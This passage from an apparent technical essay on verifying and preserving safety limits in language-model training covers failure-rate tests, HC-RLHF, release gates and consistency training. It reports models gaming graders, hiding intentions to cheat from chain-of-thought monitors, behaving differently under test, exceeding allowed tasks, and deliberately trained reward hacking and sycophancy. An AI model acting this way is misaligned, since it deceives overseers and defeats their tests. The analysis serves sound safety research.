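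The zero-failure rule also rejects many good models. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts is well within a 1% limit, but it would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. A developer can reject fewer good models by using a larger test that permits some failures. Showing a failure rate under 1% takes 473 prompts with one permitted failure and 628 with two. The developer has to choose the number of prompts and permitted failures before running the test. Adding prompts after a failure gives the model another chance to pass, which the calculation doesn't account for.

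### Paraphrases and repeated tests

These numbers assume that the prompts' results are independent. Paraphrases break this assumption. Suppose a developer writes ten wordings of each of 30 questions and sees no failures in 300 answers. If the wordings of a question always pass or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent results, which support a claim that the failure rate is under 9.5%. Claiming a rate under 1% would require 300 unrelated questions. In practice, results for different wordings of a question are usually partly correlated, so the evidence supports a limit somewhere between 1% and 9.5%.

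If the limit is on how many questions receive conflicting answers, the test should count questions. Claiming a rate under 1% then requires 299 questions with no conflicts, or 2,990 answers if each question has ten wordings. Fifty discount questions that differ only in the price are also closely related, even though they aren't paraphrases.

Testing many checkpoints on one set of prompts weakens the claim in another way. Suppose 20 checkpoints each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-prompt test, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%. If the developer releases whichever checkpoint passes, the test provides very little protection. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the problem, but the developer rarely knows by how much.

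A simple correction is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, each must pass a test that a model at the limit would pass only 0.25% of the time, which takes 117 prompts instead of 59. The correction still works if the developer learns only whether each checkpoint passed, trains again after each failure and stops at the first pass. It doesn't work if the developer reads the failed prompts and trains on similar ones, because the test set has become training data.

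### A test that can return no model

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, makes a held-out test part of the training algorithm. It belongs to the Seldonian framework, a 2019 approach in which an algorithm has to satisfy

Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here alg(D) is whatever the algorithm returns from the data D, and δ is the permitted chance of returning an unsafe model. In HC-RLHF, g is the average harm score of the model's responses minus a threshold τ. As in Safe RLHF, a separately trained cost model supplies the harm scores.

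The algorithm has three stages:

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. It trains a candidate model on the training set alone, maximising helpfulness under a deliberately strict version of the limit.
3. It runs the candidate on the safety set and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

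With m safety prompts, an average cost of c̄ and a standard deviation of s, the upper bound is

U = c̄ + t · s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 when δ is 0.1 and m is large. Suppose the average cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and the threshold is zero. With 4,000 safety prompts, U is −0.06 and the candidate passes. With 400, U is 0.03 and the algorithm returns nothing, although the average is the same. A shortage of evidence therefore counts against the model.

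The printed algorithm always compares U with zero, regardless of τ. This is correct when τ is zero, but for a stricter threshold the test must first subtract τ from each cost.

Training has to aim lower than the test requires, because a candidate exactly at the limit would usually fail. It uses the condition

average cost + K · standard deviation ≤ τ,

where K grows as the training batch or the safety set gets smaller. The researchers also inflate K, multiplying the batch part by 4 and the safety-set part by 2, since a candidate that has already adapted to the training prompts will look safer on them than it is. In the example, with batches of 64 and 4,000 safety prompts, K is about 0.69. Training would then aim for an average cost of −1.4, while the test requires only about −0.04. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the stricter condition during training, so this stage can miss its target like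 any other primal-dual method. The safety test doesn't depend on its success.

### Results and assumptions of HC-RLHF

To check the guarantee, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with δ, the permitted failure rate, set to 0.1. They measured each resulting model on a large held-out dataset, and none was unsafe. With no failures in 30 runs, the zero-failure rule gives a failure rate under 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the permitted 10%. However, the resampled datasets overlap, so the runs aren't fully independent.

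All 30 candidates also passed the safety test. The experiment therefore shows that the strict training condition produced safe candidates, but it has no example of the test rejecting an unsafe one.

A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, with 4,000 prompts set aside for the safety test. The models met all five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while those trained with Safe RLHF met only the first three. Each threshold had only one run, so this comparison can't establish either method's failure rate.

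The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, and returning nothing counts as safe. Suppose a bad training process always produces a candidate just over the limit. With δ at 0.1, the test may pass one in ten of these candidates, so every model the developer receives is unsafe. The guarantee still holds because the other nine runs return nothing. A developer who repeats the procedure until a model passes would eventually release an unsafe one.

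It also depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent safety prompts.** Ten paraphrases of one question would make the bound too narrow, just as they weaken a count of failures.
- **An approximately normal average.** This is reasonable for large samples of ordinary scores. It is less so when harm comes from a few extreme responses, which a sample of moderate size may miss.
- **Unchanged prompts after release.** The researchers acknowledge that rare harmful requests may become common, or that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

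Hoeffding's inequality, the paper's alternative to the t-test, does not assume normality but requires a known range for the costs. If costs lie between −10 and 10, the margin with 4,000 prompts grows from 0.04 to 0.34, so the candidate with an average of −0.1 would fail.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the limit applies only to the average cost, so a model can meet it and still produce some very harmful responses. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful responses could count them and use the exact calculation for counts instead of the t-test.

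### Meeting the measure without keeping the property

HC-RLHF runs its safety test on held-out prompts, but it scores the responses with the same cost model it used in training. If that cost model gives a low harm score to any response that opens with an apology, training could produce a model that apologises and then supplies dangerous instructions, and that model would pass the safety test. Adding more safety prompts would make the developer more confident in the result without correcting the scoring error.

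Limits on agreement can fail in the same way. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of conflicting answers. Before training, 10% of paraphrase pairs conflict and the classifier flags 9%. After training, it flags 0.9%, and the developer concludes that about 1% of pairs conflict. But the classifier may treat "12, though it depends on the coat" as equivalent to both 12 and 68. If training has taught the model to add such qualifications, the detection rate from before training no longer applies, and 10% of pairs could still conflict.

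A classifier can be accurate enough to evaluate an ordinary model and still be a poor training target. The more strongly training optimizes the classifier's score, the more it favours responses that the classifier scores wrongly. A hard constraint may worsen this problem, because an adaptive multiplier keeps growing until the measured violation disappears.

A second measure that training never uses provides some protection. For HC-RLHF, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to compare responses from the two Llama models on 100 new prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful on 46 and the Safe RLHF response less harmful on 29, with 25 ties. This agrees with the cost model's results and is harder to attribute to an exploited flaw in that model. But if the two methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. GPT-4 also judged only which response was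 less harmful, not whether either model met the limit.

A held-out measure is most useful when its errors differ from those of the training measure. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled data may make the same mistakes. Human judgement is slower, but a final test of 299 responses is small enough for people to read. The developer should also use the held-out measure sparingly, because training 50 models and releasing the one with the best held-out score optimises that score too, even without using it to compute gradients.

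### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

Companies that train reasoning models face this choice with the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Monitoring programs scan it for warning signs, such as a stated intention to cheat on a task. If a grader penalised those statements during reinforcement learning, the model could earn more reward by leaving them out and cheating anyway. The monitor would then find fewer warning signs even though the model behaved no better.

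On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the headings of OpenAI's post. A recommendation about how to train doesn't establish that no grader ever has access to the reasoning.

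Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI report that graders accidentally had access to the chains of thought in some of the training for recent models, and adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitoring. So a small amount of leakage may do little harm, but the developer has to check the training system to know whether a measure was really held out.

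The September guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block further progress. A model that behaves differently in tests could pass even with prompts it had never seen and a measure it had never been trained on. The sample-size calculation wouldn't help, since it assumes that the model behaves the same on test prompts and real ones.

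### Release gates

A release gate requires a model to pass a test before it is deployed. Because the gate enforces the limit outside the optimiser, the test can count failures directly instead of using a smooth surrogate, and the model need not have met the limit at every training step.

Companies already use such gates for whole models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required systems that reach its "High" capability level to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

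OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back to allow more time to meet safety standards. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before wider release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. The limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published for its own models.

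Jain also said that there is a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment. Any sensible company considers trade-offs when it sets a threshold. But if managers can lower the threshold after seeing how useful a particular model is, the gate becomes a soft penalty whose weight they choose. It can work as a hard constraint only if the company fixes the test and the threshold before seeing the results.

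Gates can also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained for long-running tasks. The trial served as a second gate, with prompts and tasks closer to real use. Staff observed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Because the same failures guided both the repairs and the new evaluations, passing those evaluations is weaker evidence than passing a test built from failures not used to improve the model.

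### After another round of fine-tuning

If the developer or a customer fine-tunes the model again, earlier tests no longer show that the limit holds. For example, OpenAI hopes to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further reinforcement learning, according to reporting that thezvi quotes. Any model those runs produce will need its own tests.

If the new model differs very little from the tested one, a developer can still use the old test results to support a weaker claim about it. Suppose a test has shown that the failure rate is under 1%, and the KL divergence from the tested model to the new one, measured over whole answers to the same kind of prompts, averages at most 0.02 nats. The calculation used earlier for a single prompt also works for these averages, so the new model's failure rate is no more than about 4.4%. But fine-tuning that teaches a model anything substantial can easily change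 it too much for such a claim to be useful.

Measured losses can be large. Entesari and Fazlyab also varied the share of harmful data among the 1,000 film-review training examples for Qwen-3.5-4B, whose aligned version started with a harmful-response rate of 35.0%. Besides plain fine-tuning and their filter, they tested Vaccine and Booster, which modify the alignment stage to make a model resist later harmful training:

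| Harmful share of new data | Plain fine-tuning (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) | Gradient filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 | 57.5 | 46.4 | 31.1 |
| 10% | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 | 32.5 |
| 25% | 51.6 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 54.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 34.0 |

Under plain fine-tuning, including 50 harmful examples among the 1,000 raised the harmful-response rate by 7.5 percentage points. A model that had passed a 40% limit before this training would have failed it afterwards. Harmless data can also make a model less safe. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that a jailbreak succeeded more often after fine-tuning on ordinary arithmetic problems.

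Vaccine and Booster did worse than plain fine-tuning at every level. Part of that difference may have existed before the film-review training, because each method uses its own alignment stage. Still, neither kept harm near the level of the ordinary aligned model, so a developer can't assume that a defence added during alignment will preserve a verified limit.

The gradient filter kept harm at or below the starting level, but it works only in training runs that apply it. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can enforce the filter and test each customer's model before serving it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train them without the filter and skip the test.

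## What the constraint costs

When a company applies the gradient filter to every customer's training run, the runs take longer, someone has to collect and check the safety examples, and the customers' models may learn less of their tasks. Later updates can also become harder, because a limit on change blocks useful changes along with harmful ones.

### The multiplier as a price

The final Lagrange multiplier gives an estimate of the lost task performance, because it is the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as the limit moves. Suppose the objective is accuracy in percentage points, the violation rate is a fraction, and the multiplier settles at 20. Tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.04 should then lower accuracy by about 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 points.

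The multiplier gives a local estimate, so it is accurate only for small changes in the limit. In the earlier two-answer example with a 40% limit, the multiplier was 1.41. Tightening that limit to 39% lowers the objective by 0.0143, against a prediction of 0.0141. Tightening it to 10% lowers the objective by 0.65, against a prediction of 0.42, because the multiplier rises as the limit tightens and reaches 3.20 at 10%. Whenever returns diminish like this, the multiplier underestimates how much a tighter limit lowers the objective and overestimates how much a looser one raises it.

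If the trade-off curve has a dent, a small tightening of the limit can reduce the gain far more than the multiplier predicts. For models A, B and C, with gains of 0, 4 and 10 points at violation rates of 0%, 5% and 10%, the multiplier under a 5% limit is 100, which predicts a loss of one point for each percentage point of tightening. But tightening the limit to 4% rules out B and leaves only A, which loses 4 points, while loosening it to 9% gains nothing.

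The multiplier from a training run may also be wrong because it is still oscillating or has hit a cap. If training limits a surrogate, the multiplier measures how much that limit affects the training objective, not how much a limit on the behaviour itself would. A multiplier of zero shows only that the current limit isn't binding.

### Sweeping the threshold

A developer can measure the full trade-off by training one model without the constraint and others at a range of thresholds, using the same data and training budget. It is more useful to plot accuracy against the violation rate, both measured on held-out data, than against the nominal threshold, which may be a poor predictor of the model's behavior.

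On film reviews, for example, Entesari and Fazlyab raised the permitted share of worsened safety examples from 1% to 20%, with the other settings fixed. Accuracy rose from 92% to 93%, a difference of two test items, and the harmful-response rate rose from 31.3% to 31.4%. The aligned model had little left to learn on this task, so these results don't show that strict limits preserve accuracy. Varying the limit on GSM8K, where the filter held accuracy far below that of plain fine-tuning, would have been more informative.

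Such a sweep is expensive. Five thresholds and an unconstrained baseline, with three random seeds each, take 18 training runs.

### Time, memory and the number of models

Entesari and Fazlyab timed the training steps of several methods on Qwen-3.5-4B, using one A100 GPU and batches of ten:

| Method | Time per step (ms) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 137 | 14.5 |
| Lisa | 139 | 14.8 |
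| Gradient filter | 282 | 16.7 |
| SafeGrad | 335 | 26.1 |
| AsFT | 526 | 16.1 |

Lisa alternates between task data and safety data while pulling the model toward its aligned version. AsFT penalises the part of a weight update that points away from the direction of alignment training. The gradient filter takes about twice as long per step as plain fine-tuning but uses only 15% more memory. SafeGrad and AsFT are even slower, yet neither lets the developer set a limit, so running time is a poor guide to how strictly a method enforces one.

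Step times also exclude the work done before fine-tuning. Vaccine and Booster, the two defences that modify the alignment stage, went through the 5,000 safety examples 20 times, compared with three times for ordinary alignment. Counting repeats, the extra passes process 85,000 examples before fine-tuning starts, while the fine-tuning run processed 20,000 task examples.

For the dual methods, memory depends mostly on how many models the developer has to train. Safe RLHF trains three, and Du and colleagues count three for the one-shot and multi-shot methods as well. Their own method trains two. SACPO (2024) also trains two, but the developer has to know the right multiplier in advance. SafeDPO (2025) trains only one. It swaps the labels on pairs where people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, then runs ordinary preference training. Du and colleagues report that SafeDPO did considerably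 worse than their method.

The count is only a rough guide to memory use. Reinforcement learning produces new answers throughout training, so the reward and cost models must stay available to score them. With a fixed set of comparisons, a developer can calculate the other models' probabilities once, store them and unload the models, which could save more memory than the count indicates. The count also includes the final language model only once, although the full algorithm of Du and colleagues trains it again for every new value of the multiplier.

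Giving each training example its own multiplier takes very little extra memory, only one number per example. Hounie and colleagues ran all their experiments in 45 GB, a quarter of a B200 GPU.

### The protected data

Both of these projects used more data for the constraint than for the task. Entesari and Fazlyab used 5,000 safety examples to protect a model while training it on 1,000 task examples. Hounie and colleagues used 12,000 safety examples and 1,000 task examples in their safety experiment.

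Both teams could draw on public safety datasets. A company that wants to preserve its own product's answers has to write the protected examples and any paraphrases itself, and set aside more for testing. It also has to check the examples more carefully than ordinary training data.

### Limits that no model can meet

With per-sample limits, a single bad example can make the problem infeasible. Suppose two annotators disagree about a request, and the protected data contains it twice, once requiring a refusal probability of at least 0.9 and once requiring at most 0.1. No model can satisfy both limits. If the two copies differ by a word, a large model can satisfy both by memorising the difference, but that is little better than having no solution.

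Noisy labels have a similar effect. If 1% of 12,000 safety labels are wrong, 120 of the constraints require the wrong behaviour. While the model violates one of them, that example's multiplier keeps growing, so training puts more and more weight on the mislabelled example.

The new task may also conflict with the protected behaviour. Suppose a shop changes its refund period from 30 days to 14, and 10% of the protected answers mention the old period. A model can still meet a 4% limit on changed answers, but only by leaving at least 6% of the protected answers out of date. If the developer also requires every refund answer to be correct, no model can meet both conditions. Taking the refund answers out of the protected set is better than raising the limit to 10%, because the higher limit would also let training change more answers that have nothing to do with refunds.

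A developer can look for infeasibility by training on the constraints alone, without the task loss. Feasibility doesn't depend on the objective, so if this model meets the limits, a failure in the full run must come from the optimiser. If it doesn't meet them, the developer can check the examples with the largest multipliers for contradictions and wrong labels.

### Relaxing the limit example by example

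Hounie and colleagues let training decide which limits to loosen. Each example i has a constraint loss ℓᵢ, the common threshold is ε, and uᵢ ≥ 0 is extra allowance for that example. The problem becomes

minimise average task loss + β · mean of uᵢ², subject to ℓᵢ ≤ ε + uᵢ for every i,

where β is the price of relaxation. Loosening one example's limit slightly improves the task loss at a rate given by its multiplier λᵢ, and adds to the relaxation cost at the rate 2βuᵢ. The best allowance is where the two are equal:

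uᵢ = λᵢ / (2β).

With β at 10, an example with a multiplier of 4 gets an allowance of 0.2, and one with a multiplier of 0.2 gets 0.01. The examples that interfere most with the task, including many mislabelled ones, therefore get the largest allowances.

This gives up the hard constraint. The cheapest allowance that satisfies the condition is exactly the amount by which the example exceeds ε, so the relaxed problem is the same as minimising

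average task loss + β · mean of ( (ℓᵢ − ε)⁺ )².

That is a soft penalty with a fixed weight, applied to the squared excess of each example, so every binding limit is exceeded slightly. A penalty proportional to uᵢ, as in the soft-margin classifiers that Hounie and colleagues cite as a precedent, would hold each limit exactly until its multiplier reached β. In their main comparison, the fixed penalty puts one weight on the constraint loss itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether training directly on the squared excess would work as well as their augmented Lagrangian.

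They tested strict and relaxed limits on the three tasks described earlier. In the safety task, a Llama-7B model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe version of itself while refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. The table gives its KL divergence from the helpful version on ordinary instructions and the share of its responses on a safety test that a classifier judged harmless:

| Training | KL divergence | Harmless responses |
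|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average limit, ε = −0.32 | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average limit, ε = −0.24 | 5 | 78% |
| Limit on every example | 0.2 | 96% |
| Relaxed limits, β = 20 | 0.12 | 77% |
| Relaxed limits, β = 10 | 0.087 | 60% |

The last three rows go from strict limits to loose ones. The strict limits were about 0.1 nats worse than the loosest setting but raised the harmless share by 36 points, so loosening them was not worthwhile here. In another test, the strict version refused every unsafe request, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, fell by 5%. For average limits and the other baselines, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate.

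Relaxation worked better in tool calling, where a 1-billion-parameter model had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and reporting that it lacked the right tool. Average limits made the model better at recognizing unanswerable requests but worse at choosing when to ask a question. Per-sample limits improved both more evenly. The relaxed version matched or beat the strict one on every type of request and almost never invented a tool call, perhaps because some of the strict limits were unreasonable.

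In the ranking task, relevance was measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right passage always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. An ordinary ranker scored 0.74, with a length-weighted score of 203, where lower is better. Requiring a margin of 3 between the relevant passage and the others gave 0.73 and 183. A margin of 1 gave 0.72 and 176, and the relaxed version gave 0.71 and 171. The relevance scores of the strict versions have an error of about 0.01, so the first drops in relevance may not be real.

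### Making bad behaviour more consistent

The most serious cost arises when the behaviour that training preserves was bad to begin with. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, measured this with models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Reward hacking:** gaming the test, for example by hard-coding the expected results.
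- **Emergent misalignment:** broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips.
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on an accidental clue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review.
- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with users who are wrong. Here the training examples showed users with correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and the models went on to confirm incorrect ones.

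They then applied seven consistency-training methods and measured how often each model still misbehaved. Five of the methods generate training answers from the model itself, for example by sampling three answers and keeping the one it gives the highest average log-probability, or by asking it to revise a draft. The other two, ACT and BCT, train the model to treat an altered prompt like a clean one.

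| Misbehaviour | Runs that reduced it, all methods | Average change, ACT (points) | Average change, BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse in three of four runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training disrupts reward hacking because it takes many forms, while sycophantic answers follow a steady pattern of validation and praise. Answers from 8- and 70-billion-parameter models diverged about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts, which fits this explanation.

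They also asked whether selecting among answers was responsible. In theory, picking the highest-scoring answer increases misbehaviour if bad answers tend to score higher. For example, if half of a model's answers are sycophantic and those always score best, the best of three is sycophantic 87.5% of the time. But in most of their tests the scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour, and training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as well as training on selected ones. Plain training on the model's own most likely answers left sycophancy roughly unchanged (−0.7 points), while choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and revising drafts raised it by 7.8. So selection or revision seems to matter for sycophancy, although the only one of these differences they single out as statistically significant involves a method that checks agreement across answer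 formats.

Other studies found that consistency training makes models less sycophantic. Gautam and colleagues almost eliminated the effect of hints such as "I think it's B". Africa and Mani attribute the conflict between their results and earlier ACT results to the starting models. An ordinary aligned model usually answers the clean prompt honestly, so training it to copy that answer makes it more honest. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the copied answers often were too. Their comparison of Llama models supports this explanation, as the base models became 19.8 points more sycophantic on average, while the instruction-tuned versions hardly changed (−0.2).

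Training also affected behaviour it didn't target. The average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The results are limited because the faults were artificial, language models judged many of the answers, and the few runs at 70 billion parameters suggested that reward hacking might increase at that size.

None of the seven methods sets a limit on disagreement. With one, training would stop rewarding further agreement once disagreement fell within the limit, which might reduce the damage. But a limit on change from the reference would also hinder a fix, just as such a limit kept the refund answers out of date.

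Choosing a better reference model can lose less accuracy than adjusting the limit. When Entesari and Fazlyab started their filter from the safer Antibody models, the harmful-response rate after GSM8K training was 34.1% instead of 54.8% on Qwen-3.5-9B, and 54.3% instead of 79.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, with slightly higher accuracy on both. On Qwen-3.5-4B, the harmful-response rate hardly changed and accuracy was lower.

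### Six objectives compared

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the drawbacks of different training objectives while keeping the model, data source and optimiser the same. They tested SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty and three other objectives. ORPO is ordinary SFT with an added preference for safe answers over unsafe ones. Conditional fine-tuning marks examples with a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe". Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.

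The experiments covered training on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. With up to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives differed in capability but hardly in resistance to jailbreaks. Differences in resistance appeared at 200,000 tokens and above. On GSM8K, attack success rose fastest under SFT and DPO, and ORPO resisted attacks best. After 800,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with ORPO had an accuracy of 60.0% and an attack success rate of 8.7%. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 73.5% and 9.3%. ORPO was also less accurate than the other objectives when training was short.

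The benefit was much less clear outside mathematics. Averaged over all amounts of training, attack success on the other three datasets ranged only from 10.8% to 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly 2 points. On GSM8K, the KL penalty had the worst average.

The results on persona drift are better evidence for the penalties. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire about the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Agreement with these traits rose clearly after long training with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting. The change under ORPO and the KL penalty was not statistically significant, though a small drift could have gone undetected. Both objectives use penalties with fixed weights, so these results show that a soft penalty can help, but not whether a hard limit would do better.

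### Variety and sensitivity to context

A limit on disagreement between samples pushes a model toward a single answer. Suppose a model opens a story in ten equally likely ways, so two samples differ 90% of the time. To bring that down to 50%, training could raise the probability of one opening to 70% and cut each of the others to about 3%. A limit on the divergence between two prompts' output distributions would let all ten openings stay equally likely for both prompts.

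Measurements of how much variety a model loses under an explicit limit are hard to find. Most of the experiments described so far measure accuracy, harm or agreement, and all three can improve while a model's writing becomes more uniform. A developer would have to measure variety separately, on prompts with many good answers.

The BCT training that stopped Gemma from adopting a tyrant's identity also stopped it from playing Marie Curie, which is some direct evidence of lost sensitivity to context. A second constraint, like Hounie and colleagues' limit on refusals of safe prompts, can guard against this. For paraphrases, the equivalent would use pairs of similar prompts whose answers should differ, such as questions about a 15% and a 50% discount on the same coat.

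### Limits over several updates

The constraint makes a model harder to adapt as updates accumulate. If a company limits changes to 4% of the original model's answers and never replaces that reference, all later updates have to share that 4%. If it instead uses each new version as the reference for the next update, each update can change another 4%, but after five updates as many as 20% of the original answers may have changed. A compromise is to keep the original reference and remove protected answers one by one as the company decides to change them. This takes more work, but someone approves each change.

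### Costs of the limit and costs of the method

Some of the lost performance comes from the limit itself and would remain even with a perfect optimiser. Nobody can calculate that part for a large network, but comparing methods gives an upper bound. In the safety experiment of Hounie and colleagues, average limits lost 9% of the win rate, while per-sample limits reached the same refusal rate and lost only 5%. The requirement to refuse therefore accounts for at most 5%, and the rest of the 9% came from the method. Similarly, if a developer had required an attack success rate below 10%, both ORPO and inoculation prompting would have passed after 800,000 tokens, so meeting that limit did not require ORPO's lower accuracy.

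A model that violates the constraint less often than the developer allows may also be losing accuracy unnecessarily. If the developer permits a 5% violation rate and the trained model's rate is 1% on held-out prompts, the surrogate is probably too strict, and loosening it may recover some accuracy. If repeated runs at the same threshold give very different accuracies, better optimisation may also recover some of the lost accuracy.

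The choice of training target can also cause damage unrelated to any limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. They attribute forgetting to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exact wording, so after a short SFT stage they rewarded translations that were close in meaning to the reference text. Their model scored 5.15 points higher than an SFT model on a test of Chinese reading comprehension, an ability Qwen3-4B had before training.

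Their reward includes a check that the output stays in one language, but this is a weighted term, not the hard constraint they describe. Similarity adds up to 1.5 to the reward and language consistency adds 1, so a mixed-language answer with perfect similarity earns 1.5, while a consistent one with a similarity score of 0.3 earns only 1.45. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the SFT model trained for three epochs at 40 times the learning rate of the reinforcement-learning stage, which lasted one epoch. Smaller updates alone could explain some of the ability that the reinforcement-learning model kept.
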